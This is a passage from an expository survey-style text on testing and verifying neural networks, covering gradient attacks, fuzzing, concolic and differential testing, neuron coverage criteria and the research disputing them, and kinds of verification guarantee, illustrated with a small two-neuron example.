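A tester has to decide which inputs to try and how to tell a faulty output from a correct one. The second decision is trivial for the two-neuron network and the false claim "y ≤ 1.99", so the example is useful for comparing search methods.

### Random sampling and gradient attacks

Random sampling picks each input without regard to earlier results. In 100 random tests of "y ≤ 1.99", it finds no violations about 78 per cent of the time. For a given number of tests, the chance of finding a violation depends only on the share of inputs that fail, not on the size of the network, so rare faults take longer to find than common ones.

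A gradient attack uses the weights to choose a direction. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each input number grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving the input numbers by the same amount ε, each in whichever direction raises a chosen quantity L:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

For a classifier, L is usually a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. For the property "y ≤ 1.99", L can be y itself. At (0.2, 0.1) both ReLUs are active and y = 2·x1, so the gradient is (2, 0) and its sign is (1, 0). A step of length 1 leads to (1.2, 0.1), which is outside the square. Reducing x1 to 1 gives (1, 0.1), which is a counterexample because y = 2 there.

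One step is not always enough. At (−0.5, 0.6) only the first ReLU is active, so y = x1 + x2, and a step of length 1 ends at (0.5, 1) after clipping to the allowed range, where y is only 1.5. A second step reaches (1, 1), where y = 2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes its loop for classifiers, which shifts the input by a small random amount, takes an FGSM step, moves any number outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit, and continues until the label changes or time runs out. Moving the numbers back is the projection, which keeps the search inside the region where a violation would count.

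The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also appears in many of the experiments on coverage, minimises c·L + ‖δ‖. Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, L is a loss that falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the loss and the size of the change.

An attack on this network stalls if it starts in the flat quarter of the square, at a point such as (−0.5, 0), but random restarts are enough to solve this. Repeated steps from any other starting point reach y = 2, so ten random starts would all fail only about once in a million tries. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points stall, so no number of failed restarts can prove that there is no counterexample. Verifiers run the same attacks because they can find counterexamples.

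### Fuzzing and concolic testing

A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs called seeds. It picks one, alters it, runs the network on the result, and adds the altered input to the pool if it caused something new. DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers from 2019, changes an image's contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and shifts, scales, shears and rotates it. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepHunter discards any altered image that differs too much from the original, to preserve the picture's meaning.

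"Something new" usually means higher coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that tests that exercise more behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

A fuzzer needs no gradient, so it can leave the flat quarter of the square. Suppose it changes (−0.5, 0) to (0.2, 0.1) and keeps the new input because it switches on both ReLUs for the first time. No later input can switch on a new ReLU, so if new activations are the only feedback, the fuzzer's search for the thin strip where y exceeds 1.99 is then no better guided than random sampling.

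Concolic testing combines a concrete run with symbolic reasoning. The tester runs the network on one input and records which ReLUs were on. A program then writes the network as linear constraints that switch one chosen ReLU and keep the rest of the pattern, and solves for the nearest input that satisfies them. At (−0.5, 0) both ReLUs are off. To turn on only the first, the program can require x1 + x2 ≥ 0.1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and minimise the larger of the changes to x1 and x2. The answer is (−0.2, 0.3), which a gradient search could not reach from (−0.5, 0) because the gradient there is zero.

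*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this method on small and medium-sized networks and a gradient search on large ones. Each linear program is easy to solve because the on-off pattern is fixed, which is also why the last cases in a verifier's proof are easy. But a concolic tester visits only the patterns that its coverage goals require, not all of them, so it cannot conclude that a property holds.

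### Comparing networks, and relations that replace the right answer

Most networks have no equivalent of the 1.99 limit, so a search needs another way to recognise a fault. Differential testing runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If only one answer can be right, a disagreement means at least one network is wrong, and nobody has to label the input.

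Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, turned this into a gradient search. Their program starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to some class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the input to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum keeps the other networks at c while the second term pushes network j away from it. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that no test has activated so far, and λ2 sets how much this matters. After each step the program adjusts the change to keep the input realistic. For photographs, one such rule allows it only to brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount.

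They tried this on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, recognising objects, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. They found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, starting from 2,000 inputs for each. One steering network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks share, because they agree on it. Disagreements between very similar networks are also hard to find. Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on data that differed by one image in 60,000, and the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training data differed by 10,000 images, it needed about 257 steps on average. A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues use a majority vote when they need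 a label, which assumes that most of the networks are right.

A metamorphic relation needs only one network. It specifies how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way, so it can replace a known right answer. In the two-neuron network, reversing the sign of x2 swaps the outputs of the two ReLUs, so y should stay the same. A tester can compare the outputs for (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.2) without knowing that both should be 1. If the weight of x2 in the first sum were mistakenly 0.9 instead of 1, the outputs would be 0.98 and 1.02, and the comparison would reveal the mistake. But the same comparison can't reveal that y violates the property by exceeding 1.99, because the outputs for inputs such as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) still match, at 2.

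Local robustness is a metamorphic relation in which the label is expected to stay the same. DeepTest, a 2018 tool, applies metamorphic relations to steering networks by making geometric changes to the camera image. DeepRoad goes further by changing the weather in a road scene to rain or snow.

Such relations depend on the assumption that the expected answer is still correct for the altered input. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest and looked at the images. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angle as the label. A wrong answer on a blank image is weak evidence of a fault, because a human driver couldn't steer from it either.

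### Neuron coverage and its extensions

None of these methods tells a tester when to stop. Software engineers often use code coverage for this, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. It is useless for a neural network, where almost every input runs the same code. For all 15 networks in the DeepXplore experiments, ten random inputs were enough to run every line. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage:

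NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold, often 0. The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x", but in the experiments a neuron counts as covered once a single input activates it. Huang and colleagues describe the measure as the neural-network variant of statement coverage.

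On the input (0.2, 0.1), the two ReLUs return 0.3 and 0.1. Both are above 0, so this single test achieves full neuron coverage, but it gives y = 0.4 and finds no fault. Low coverage is more informative here. If a suite contains only (−0.5, 0), its coverage is 0, and the tester can tell that neither ReLU has ever been on.

Full coverage can be nearly as easy on larger networks. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) cite experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100 per cent coverage, and they report that faulty behaviour remains to be found beyond that point. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold t, so a coverage figure means little without it. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of unaltered images on eight networks. Average coverage was 86 per cent with t = 0, 23 per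 cent with t = 0.2 and about 1 per cent with t = 0.75.

The DeepGauge project introduced finer criteria in 2018. Several use the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. Suppose the training data filled the square, so that both ReLUs in the example range from 0 to 2. The single test (0.2, 0.1) then scores as follows.

| Criterion | What it counts | Score of the test (0.2, 0.1) |
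|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0) | neurons with an output above t in some test | 2 of 2 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10) | equal sections of each neuron's training range that some test reaches | 2 of 20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | zones below and above each neuron's training range that some test reaches | 0 of 4 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | only the zones above the range | 0 of 2 |
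| Top-k neuron coverage (k = 1) | neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer in some test | 1 of 2 |
| Top-k neuron patterns (k = 1) | different combinations of most active neurons across layers | 1 (a count with no percentage) |

The k-multisection criterion is much harder to satisfy than plain neuron coverage, but satisfying it fully does not guarantee finding a fault. Ten tests of the form (s/2, s/2), with s = 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9, put the first ReLU in each of its ten sections. Ten more of the form (s/2, −s/2) do the same for the second. These 20 tests reach 100 per cent coverage, but the largest y among them is 1.9, so they miss the fault. With more than 200 sections per neuron, the top section would contain only values above 1.99, and any test that reached it would violate the property. Using more sections works here because the faulty inputs include those where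 a single neuron is at its maximum. If a fault depended on a combination of moderate values, tests could miss it however many sections were used.

In this example, neuron boundary coverage stays at zero however good the tests are, because no input in the square moves a ReLU's output outside the range 0 to 2.

### Pairs of neurons and surprising inputs

Guidance for the most critical aviation software calls for a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". When b = 0 is false and c ≠ 4 is true, changing a > 3 from false to true makes the whole decision change from false to true. Four well-chosen tests can show this kind of effect for all three conditions.

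To adapt the idea to networks, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also switches. Unlike true-or-false conditions, the earlier neurons can also change in size without switching, and this can make the later neuron switch. Value-sign coverage deals with this case. The four criteria in the family differ in whether each of the two neurons must switch or only change its value by a large enough amount.

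The tests (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.1) give an example of value-sign coverage if we add an output equal to y − 1.99. Both ReLUs are on in both tests, but the new output changes from negative to positive. A pair of tests can satisfy the criterion for this output only if it includes a counterexample, so the criterion helps the tester find the fault. If the property is true, however, no pair of tests can satisfy the criterion, and without a proof the tester would not know whether to keep looking. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures MC/DC coverage, neuron coverage and four of the DeepGauge criteria.

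Surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compares tests with the training data. An input's activation trace is the list of outputs that a chosen group of neurons produces for it. One version of surprise is −log f(x), where f estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the trace of x. Another, as Yan and colleagues define it, divides the distance to the nearest training trace with the same label by the distance to the nearest one with a different label. A test at distance 1 from its own class and 4 from any other has a surprise of 0.25, while a test equally far from both has a surprise of 1. To compute coverage, the tester sets a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divides the range between them into buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain a test. The result depends on the limits and the buckets, just as neuron coverage depends on its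 threshold.

### The early case for coverage

The first evidence for neuron coverage came from the DeepXplore experiments of 2017. Pei and colleagues ran 200 pairs of digit images through a classifier with 268 neurons. A typical image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. So a more varied set of images activates more neurons, but the comparison did not test whether it also finds more faults.

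In another experiment, Pei and colleagues ran the disagreement search on digits three times with the coverage term switched off (λ2 = 0) and three times with it on (λ2 = 1), from 2,000 starting images each time. With the term on, coverage rose by one or two percentage points, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. They still count the result in favour of coverage, because the average distance between the generated images and their starting images grew, from 238 to 283 in the first pair of runs. They argue that a larger number of disagreements may just repeat one underlying fault.

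That argument is reasonable, but they did not count underlying faults. They measured how far each image moved from its own starting point, and that distance would also grow if the program made larger changes of the same kind. Retraining supported the argument more directly. Adding 100 generated images to the training data of three digit classifiers improved accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding random or adversarial images did.

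DeepGauge (2018) reported that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage on most of its new criteria, and suggested that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. However, this result does not show that choosing tests to raise coverage helps find faults.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised a related objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were sparse there. They concluded that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the conclusion in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

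### Experiments that raised coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of the early experiments in 2020. They used eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering, and began each test suite with 100 images. They altered the images with PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, adding a term that rewards even activity across a layer's neurons. They varied this term's weight from 0 to 100,000, along with other settings, to produce 2,095 suites with different levels of coverage. They measured fault detection by the attack's success rate.

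If coverage were a good guide, test suites with higher coverage would contain more successful attacks. Testing this on eight networks, with two attacks and four coverage thresholds, gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), 33 were negative, and eight had no value. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same digit-recognition network under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67.

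Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because an optimiser with two goals usually does worse on each. The average attack success rate fell from 65 per cent without the coverage term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It provides less evidence about suites that have high coverage for other reasons, such as a wider choice of photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues present their finding as a lack of correlation and say they do not consider coverage useless.

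Harel-Canada and colleagues also found side effects. They compared coverage with two automatic measures of how natural the images looked, and in 44 of 64 correlations, higher coverage went with less natural images. In a separate trial, they took 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, that the network classified correctly. After they raised neuron coverage by about 40 per cent, the network labelled 45 per cent of the images as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so turning other digits into 8s is an easy way to raise coverage.

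Because their own way of raising coverage might have caused these results, the researchers repeated the analysis on test suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest. In the DeepXplore suites, coverage had no strong positive correlation with fault detection, naturalness or variety of outputs. In the DeepTest suites, it had a strong positive correlation only with variety of outputs.

Yan and colleagues tested in the same year whether coverage helps to improve a network. For eight image classifiers, they generated a large pool of adversarial examples. In each of ten rounds, they added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data and retrained the network. Coverage rose steadily. They then compared 12 versions of the coverage criteria with 11 attack measures, such as how often attacks succeeded and how large a change they needed. All the correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4. The coverage-guided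 tools also made larger and more visible changes to images than gradient attacks did. Retraining on the tools' output helped against the same kind of change but not against PGD, while training on PGD examples helped against PGD but not against the tools' changes.

In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (2023), Piat, Fadili and Jurie built coverage into both training and attacks. Their measure is higher when each neuron's values are spread more evenly over its range, which makes it smooth enough for gradient methods. On a set of photographed house numbers, the PGD attack reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 95 per cent to 24. Training for coverage raised accuracy under attack to 47 per cent, while training on PGD examples, the standard defence, raised it to 88.

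Adding a heavily weighted coverage term to the PGD attack weakened it in tests by Piat and colleagues. The normally trained network kept an accuracy of 90 per cent instead of 24 on one image set, 88 instead of 7 on another, and 79 instead of 13 on the third. A tester who wants adversarial examples would do better to run the attack without the coverage term.

All of these experiments used image networks that are small by the standards of 2026. The largest in the 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues had about 563,000 neurons. There is little evidence from other kinds of network. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an earlier study of two networks that learned to play the game Mountain Car, in which high neuron coverage was not associated with high scores. But a game score measures how well a network plays, so this result doesn't show whether higher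 coverage helps tests expose faults.

### A replacement criterion and its critics

One reply to these results was that the criteria were badly designed and that a better one would work. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a coverage criterion and introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which they designed to meet all eight. Among other things, it had to use a neuron's exact output instead of a threshold, take account of correlations between neurons, and have no settings to tune. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs over the test suite. For a layer of m neurons it is

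NLC_l = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|,

where cov(n_i, n_j) is the covariance, a measure of how far the outputs of two neurons vary together. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this measure is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did and more.

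Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and updated the score only when a new test raised it. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the program keeps all four values and ends at 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, it ignores the others and stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times to measure this effect. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was at most 4.2 per cent on small photographs and reached 10.4 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total score. NLC has no maximum either, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

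Older criteria avoid the first two problems because they count separate items, and a new test can't remove an item from the count. They behave like coverage because of their thresholds and sections, which Yuan and colleagues had criticised as arbitrary. Kim and colleagues accept that a continuous measure without these faults may be possible.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence. Yuan and colleagues compared a standard test set of 10,000 images with a second set, made by adding small adversarial changes to 1,000 of those images without changing the network's answers. They assumed that a good criterion must give the standard set the higher score, and only NLC did. Kim and colleagues object that such changes move images closer to the point where the network's answer changes, which can make the images better tests.

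One experiment tested the assumption that altered images are worse than ordinary ones at exposing faulty networks. It used 101 copies of an image classifier, each with a deliberate fault of a kind developers commonly introduce. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty networks and the altered set exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

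Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and fault detection shouldn't always be expected to rise together. A suite of only rare, difficult inputs might expose many faults yet leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested. They report a more encouraging result for input distribution coverage, a criterion from 2023. A separate network learns the main features in which inputs vary, and the criterion counts how many combinations of those features the tests include, without looking at the tested network's neurons. This measure correlated strongly with fault detection, which suggests that input variety may be a better guide than neuron activity.

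In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem. To settle the question, Kim and colleagues propose comparing coverage criteria on series of test suites, each containing the one before, and counting the real or deliberately planted faults that each suite exposes. Most studies of coverage have counted only adversarial examples as faults, but developers also have to find coding errors and badly chosen training settings. Kim and colleagues recommend using planted faults until a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists.

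## Surveys that cover both verification and testing

Surveys that cover both proof methods and test methods differ on where one ends and the other begins. Huang and colleagues explain the distinction in the most detail. Their survey first appeared in 2018, and the 2020 version discusses 202 papers on verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and explaining a network's decisions.

The survey starts from how regulated industries approve products. Before a new aircraft or car goes into service, its manufacturer must show an authority that it behaves correctly. The survey calls this certification and treats verification and testing as the two techniques that can supply evidence for it. It also reviews adversarial attacks, but says they cannot certify a network because their results give no clear evidence of safety.

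Under Huang and colleagues' definition, verification must provide "provable guarantees for its results". Testing gives up these guarantees to reduce computation, and is used to find bugs or support an assurance case. Huang and colleagues also call for careful checks on whether test coverage means the same thing for networks as for ordinary software. An input to a program follows one path through the code, whereas an input to a network activates many neurons at once, and a single neuron can rarely change the outcome.

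### Four kinds of guarantee

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the kind of guarantee they give. A deterministic guarantee establishes exactly whether a property holds. Sherlock, a tool from 2018, provides one by alternating between search and proof. It follows the gradient to a local maximum of the output, then uses a mixed-integer solver to check whether any input in the region gives a higher value. In the two-neuron network, a search from (−0.5, 0) stops at y = 0. The solver returns an input with a positive output, and a new search from there reaches y = 2. The solver then finds no higher output, so 2 is the maximum.

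A one-sided guarantee is an upper or a lower bound, such as the interval bound y ≤ 4. It can prove a property but cannot refute one. In 2018 Wong and Kolter used a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input could cause, and trained a network to keep that bound low. Their digit classifier provably gets less than 5.8 per cent of test images wrong under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The method can reject an image on which the network is robust, because the bound may be loose.

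Converging bounds enclose the true value from both sides and get closer with more computation. DeepGO, also from 2018, uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the two-neuron network, moving each input by at most r changes each sum by at most 2r and y by at most 4r. Running the network at the centre of the square gives y = 0, so the maximum lies between 0 and 4. Cutting the square into four and running the network at each centre gives a highest output of 1. Every point is now within 0.5 of a centre, so the maximum lies between 1 and 3. Sixteen squares narrow this to between 1.5 and 2.5, which proves "y ≤ 2.5". The number of pieces multiplies with every input that may change, and Huang and colleagues note that this limits DeepGO even though it can handle large networks.

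A statistical guarantee attaches a probability or an error margin to the answer. The main example is CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant instead of proving one. It measures the gradient at many random points near an input, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to estimate the steepest gradient in the area. At the input (0.2, 0), for example, y is 0.4, and the label changes from "low" to "high" once y exceeds 1. Wherever the gradient is not zero, moving both inputs by r changes y by at most 2r, so the estimate from the samples is 2. The output can rise by 0.6 before the label changes, so the estimated safe distance is 0.6/2 = 0.3. This is the correct distance, whereas the proved constant of 4 guarantees only 0.15.

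In 2020 these classes also differed in the size of network they could handle. Huang and colleagues wrote that one-sided methods could handle up to 10,000 hidden neurons (a few thousand, in another passage), when leading networks already had millions. They wrote that methods with converging bounds or statistical guarantees could work with networks that large, under various restrictions. Later verifiers have handled more than 10,000 hidden neurons, but the broader criticism in the survey, that a method either fails to scale or gives loose bounds, is less outdated.

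### A test method that can become a proof

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents a method that searches for small changes to an image that alter its classification. Huang and colleagues list it in their survey's table of verification methods, among those with converging bounds, and also in the tables of testing methods and attacks.

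The method needs no access to the network's weights. An image-processing algorithm first picks out the features of a picture that are likely to matter to a viewer. The search is then a game in which one player chooses a feature and the other changes a pixel within it. Monte Carlo tree search explores the possible moves by playing many games to the end at random and spending more time on moves that have led to good results. A game ends when the label changes or the image differs too much from the original.

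Each move changes a number in the image by a fixed amount τ, so the game can reach only the images on a grid. If the program explores every grid image in the region and finds none with a different label, and the grid is so fine that the network cannot change its answer between grid points, then no adversarial example exists anywhere in the region. Similarly, the sixteen runs on the two-neuron network were ordinary tests that formed a proof when combined with the Lipschitz constant.

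The hard part is showing that the grid is fine enough. Wicker and colleagues require τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that comes with a change of label. But ℓ is zero for a continuous network, because two images just on either side of a label boundary can have almost identical confidences. They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images or computing it with a proof method. The estimate would not support a proof, and an exact computation would return zero. The sixteen-square argument avoids this problem because it uses the output at each grid point separately.

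Even with a suitable grid, the search is far too large to finish. Wicker and colleagues put the number of game states at roughly 1,000^20 (10^60) for small images and 50,000^100 for ordinary photographs. The program therefore stops at a time limit, or when it has not improved on its best adversarial example for a set number of rounds. With a minute per image, it changed 14.1 pixels on average to alter a digit's label. According to figures from an earlier paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 8.5. This suggests that a minute was too short to find the smallest changes.

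The search was very effective as a test. Wicker and colleagues used it to test the winning network from a traffic-light recognition contest on 1,000 dashboard photographs. Changing about five of the 37,632 numbers in an image was enough, on average, to change the network's classification, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. In one photograph, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90 per cent confidence.

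Four of the five methods that Huang and colleagues credit with converging bounds also appear in their table of attacks. Such a method has two parts, and the first can be used alone as an attack. DeepGame, a successor to the method of Wicker and colleagues, uses tree search to find adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. A separate algorithm raises the lower bound, and a proof of robustness has to come from this second part.

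### Whether a statistical guarantee counts as verification

Huang and colleagues require a provable guarantee but then accept statistical guarantees where "a mathematical proof is hard to achieve". They also report an objection to CLEVER from Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). An attack that misses the smallest harmful change makes a network look more robust than it is, so a security guarantee needs a lower bound on the size of that change. Goodfellow objects that CLEVER only estimates this bound, which does not provide the guarantee. He showed that gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of no use to attackers, makes CLEVER's estimates too high as well.

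Rounding is a simple way to mask gradients. If the two-neuron network first rounds its inputs to one decimal place, its output rises in steps and is flat between them, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. Judging by the samples around (0.2, 0), y would seem unable to change, but the input (0.6, 0) still gives y = 1.2 and the label "high".

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the method. CLEVER reads the network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It also samples widely enough that it will probably escape a small area of masked gradients. The paper's remaining concern is a layer with no usable gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values. These points make a bad estimate less likely, but a user still cannot tell whether the estimate for a particular network is too high. Huang and colleagues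 say CLEVER has a soundness problem but still class it as a verification method.

Other statistical methods prove a different property. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that sample altered images from a region and certify that, for example, 99.99 per cent of the images in that region keep their label. The calculation resembles the one for the 1,000 random tests of the small network, and it too supports a claim only about how common failures are.

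In the small network, a statistical method could correctly certify "y ≤ 1.999999" at the 99.99 per cent level, although one input in four million violates it. Wang and colleagues describe an approach that treats a failure probability below a threshold as zero and then counts the region as verified. Here, that last step would turn the correct finding that violations are rare into the false claim that the bound holds for every input.

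There are practical reasons to accept statistical guarantees. Mangal and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues credit with the idea of probabilistic verification, argued that a requirement that allows rare failures is more realistic than worst-case robustness, which real networks can hardly satisfy. Sampling also works on large networks and on random noise. If a camera has to cope with noise, the engineer may just need to know what share of images fail. But if an attacker is looking for a failing image, worst-case robustness still matters, and it would be a mistake to call it verified because a statistical guarantee leaves it undecided.

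CLEVER's classification is also unsettled. Wang and colleagues have a separate class for statistical verification, but they put CLEVER among the formal methods, as one that gives a lower bound, a claim Goodfellow objected to.

### Attacks, specifications and whole systems

The abstract of the survey by Wang and colleagues divides the field by the source of the disturbance, assigning deliberate attacks to verification and random corruption, such as blur, snow or a distorted signal, to testing. This fits some common practice, such as ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. An average score is informative there because nobody is choosing the worst case. The body of the survey, however, places adversarial attacks under testing and includes methods for random noise in its verification chapter.

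The same survey contains a more useful distinction, based on the distance to the nearest counterexample. A proof gives a lower bound on this distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For the input (0.2, 0), the Lipschitz constant of 4 proves that the label does not change up to a distance of 0.15, and the counterexample (0.6, 0) shows that it can change at 0.4. The true limit is 0.3. Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that inputs outside the upper bound will fail, because the attack shows only that one input at that distance does. The input (−0.5, 0) is further away and still has the label "low".

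Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, distinguish verification from testing by what each requires. Verification needs a formal specification of the system and its environment, but testing needs only test samples, so engineers can test a system that they cannot fully specify. The distinction is less clear for falsification, which also needs a formal property but gives no proof.

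Mohseni and colleagues add a middle category, "quantitative and semi-formal verification", which combines very different kinds of evidence. It includes VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated scenes for violations of a formal specification, which is testing by Huang and colleagues' definition. It also includes a training method by Dvijotham and colleagues that computes an upper bound on the worst violation of a property. If the bound rules out any violation, the property is proved for every input.

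Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, begin with autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, in which a neural network is one component among many. They consider it unrealistic to verify every part of such a machine, which they say would be far harder than proving that every component of a modern microprocessor meets a complete specification. They therefore expect some of the most practical safeguards to come from monitoring the machine while it runs.

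One such safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex controller run until a monitor predicts danger, then switches to a simpler, trusted controller. In a version Xiang and colleagues describe, the monitor takes tens of milliseconds to compute a set containing every state the machine could soon reach. If the set contains no unsafe state, the complex controller can continue. This proves safety only for the next few moments from the current state, so engineers don't have to verify the controller for every possible input beforehand.

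Sim-ATAV, another system in their survey, tests a whole simulated car under combinations of conditions and looks for unexpected behaviour. In such a test, a wrong label from the car's vision network matters if it affects how the car drives. Under local robustness, by contrast, every change of label counts as a failure, even one that the rest of the system would correct.

### How the surveys chose their papers

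Huang and colleagues say they aim to cover past and current research, and they show how many of the papers they survey appeared each year from 2008 to 2018. They give no search terms or rules for inclusion, so the rise in these counts is weak evidence of the field's growth. Their selection also favours work they know well. All five methods in the class with converging bounds come from papers that at least one of them co-wrote. The class is a real category, but its prominence in the survey does not show that many other researchers use such methods.

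Wang and colleagues report a much wider search, which found more than 3,000 documents from 1975 to 2023. They analysed over 400, including 30 reviews and 15 standards, and cite 168 references. A search this wide is unlikely to miss a whole family of methods. But the introduction does not give the search terms or the reasons for excluding documents, so another team could not repeat the selection or check it for bias.

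Mohseni and colleagues started from key papers on machine learning safety, along with software safety literature and standards. They then followed the literature backwards and forwards through conference proceedings, journals and Google Scholar, and reviewed 300 papers. This approach finds work connected to the starting papers well, but it can miss groups of researchers whose work those papers do not cite. They also tried to balance the number of papers on each topic, so their counts for verification and testing do not measure how much research each has attracted.

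Xiang and colleagues mostly summarise one paper per paragraph. For the long section on control by neural networks, they say only that they chose "influential and novel papers", and they summarise one paper on industrial process control twice. The survey is useful for finding methods that existed in October 2018, but a method's absence from it does not show that nobody had tried it.

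## Surveys of verification alone and of testing alone

Several surveys of verification cover much the same methods, and two of them also report results from running those methods on common problems. These results are useful because many published speed comparisons come from developers testing a new verifier against older ones.

### Eighteen verification methods in one framework

Liu and colleagues sort 18 methods by three basic operations. A reachability method passes a set of inputs through the layers and computes a set that contains every output those inputs can produce. An optimisation method turns the network into constraints and looks for an input that breaks the property, or for a bound that proves no such input exists. A search method explores cases, such as smaller input regions or on-off patterns of the ReLUs, and uses reachability or optimisation to check each case.

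Besides a bare verdict, they distinguish three kinds of result. A counterexample result includes an input that breaks the property, such as (1, 1) for "y ≤ 1.99" in the two-neuron network. A reachability result is the set of outputs that the network can produce, which for the whole square is [0, 2]. An adversarial result is the distance from a given input x0 to the nearest violation:

ε(x0) = min ‖x − x0‖ over all x with f(x) outside Y.

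For the input (0.2, 0), with the label "low", this distance is 0.3. One such distance is enough to determine whether the network is locally robust at that input for any ε. Similarly, an exact reachable set is enough to determine whether y stays within any given limit. An approximate set, such as the interval bound [0, 4], is enough for fewer limits.

Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. Termination, the guarantee that the program eventually stops, is a separate requirement. They describe all the methods they discuss as sound and terminating, so the important difference between them is completeness.

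### What happened when Liu and colleagues ran the methods

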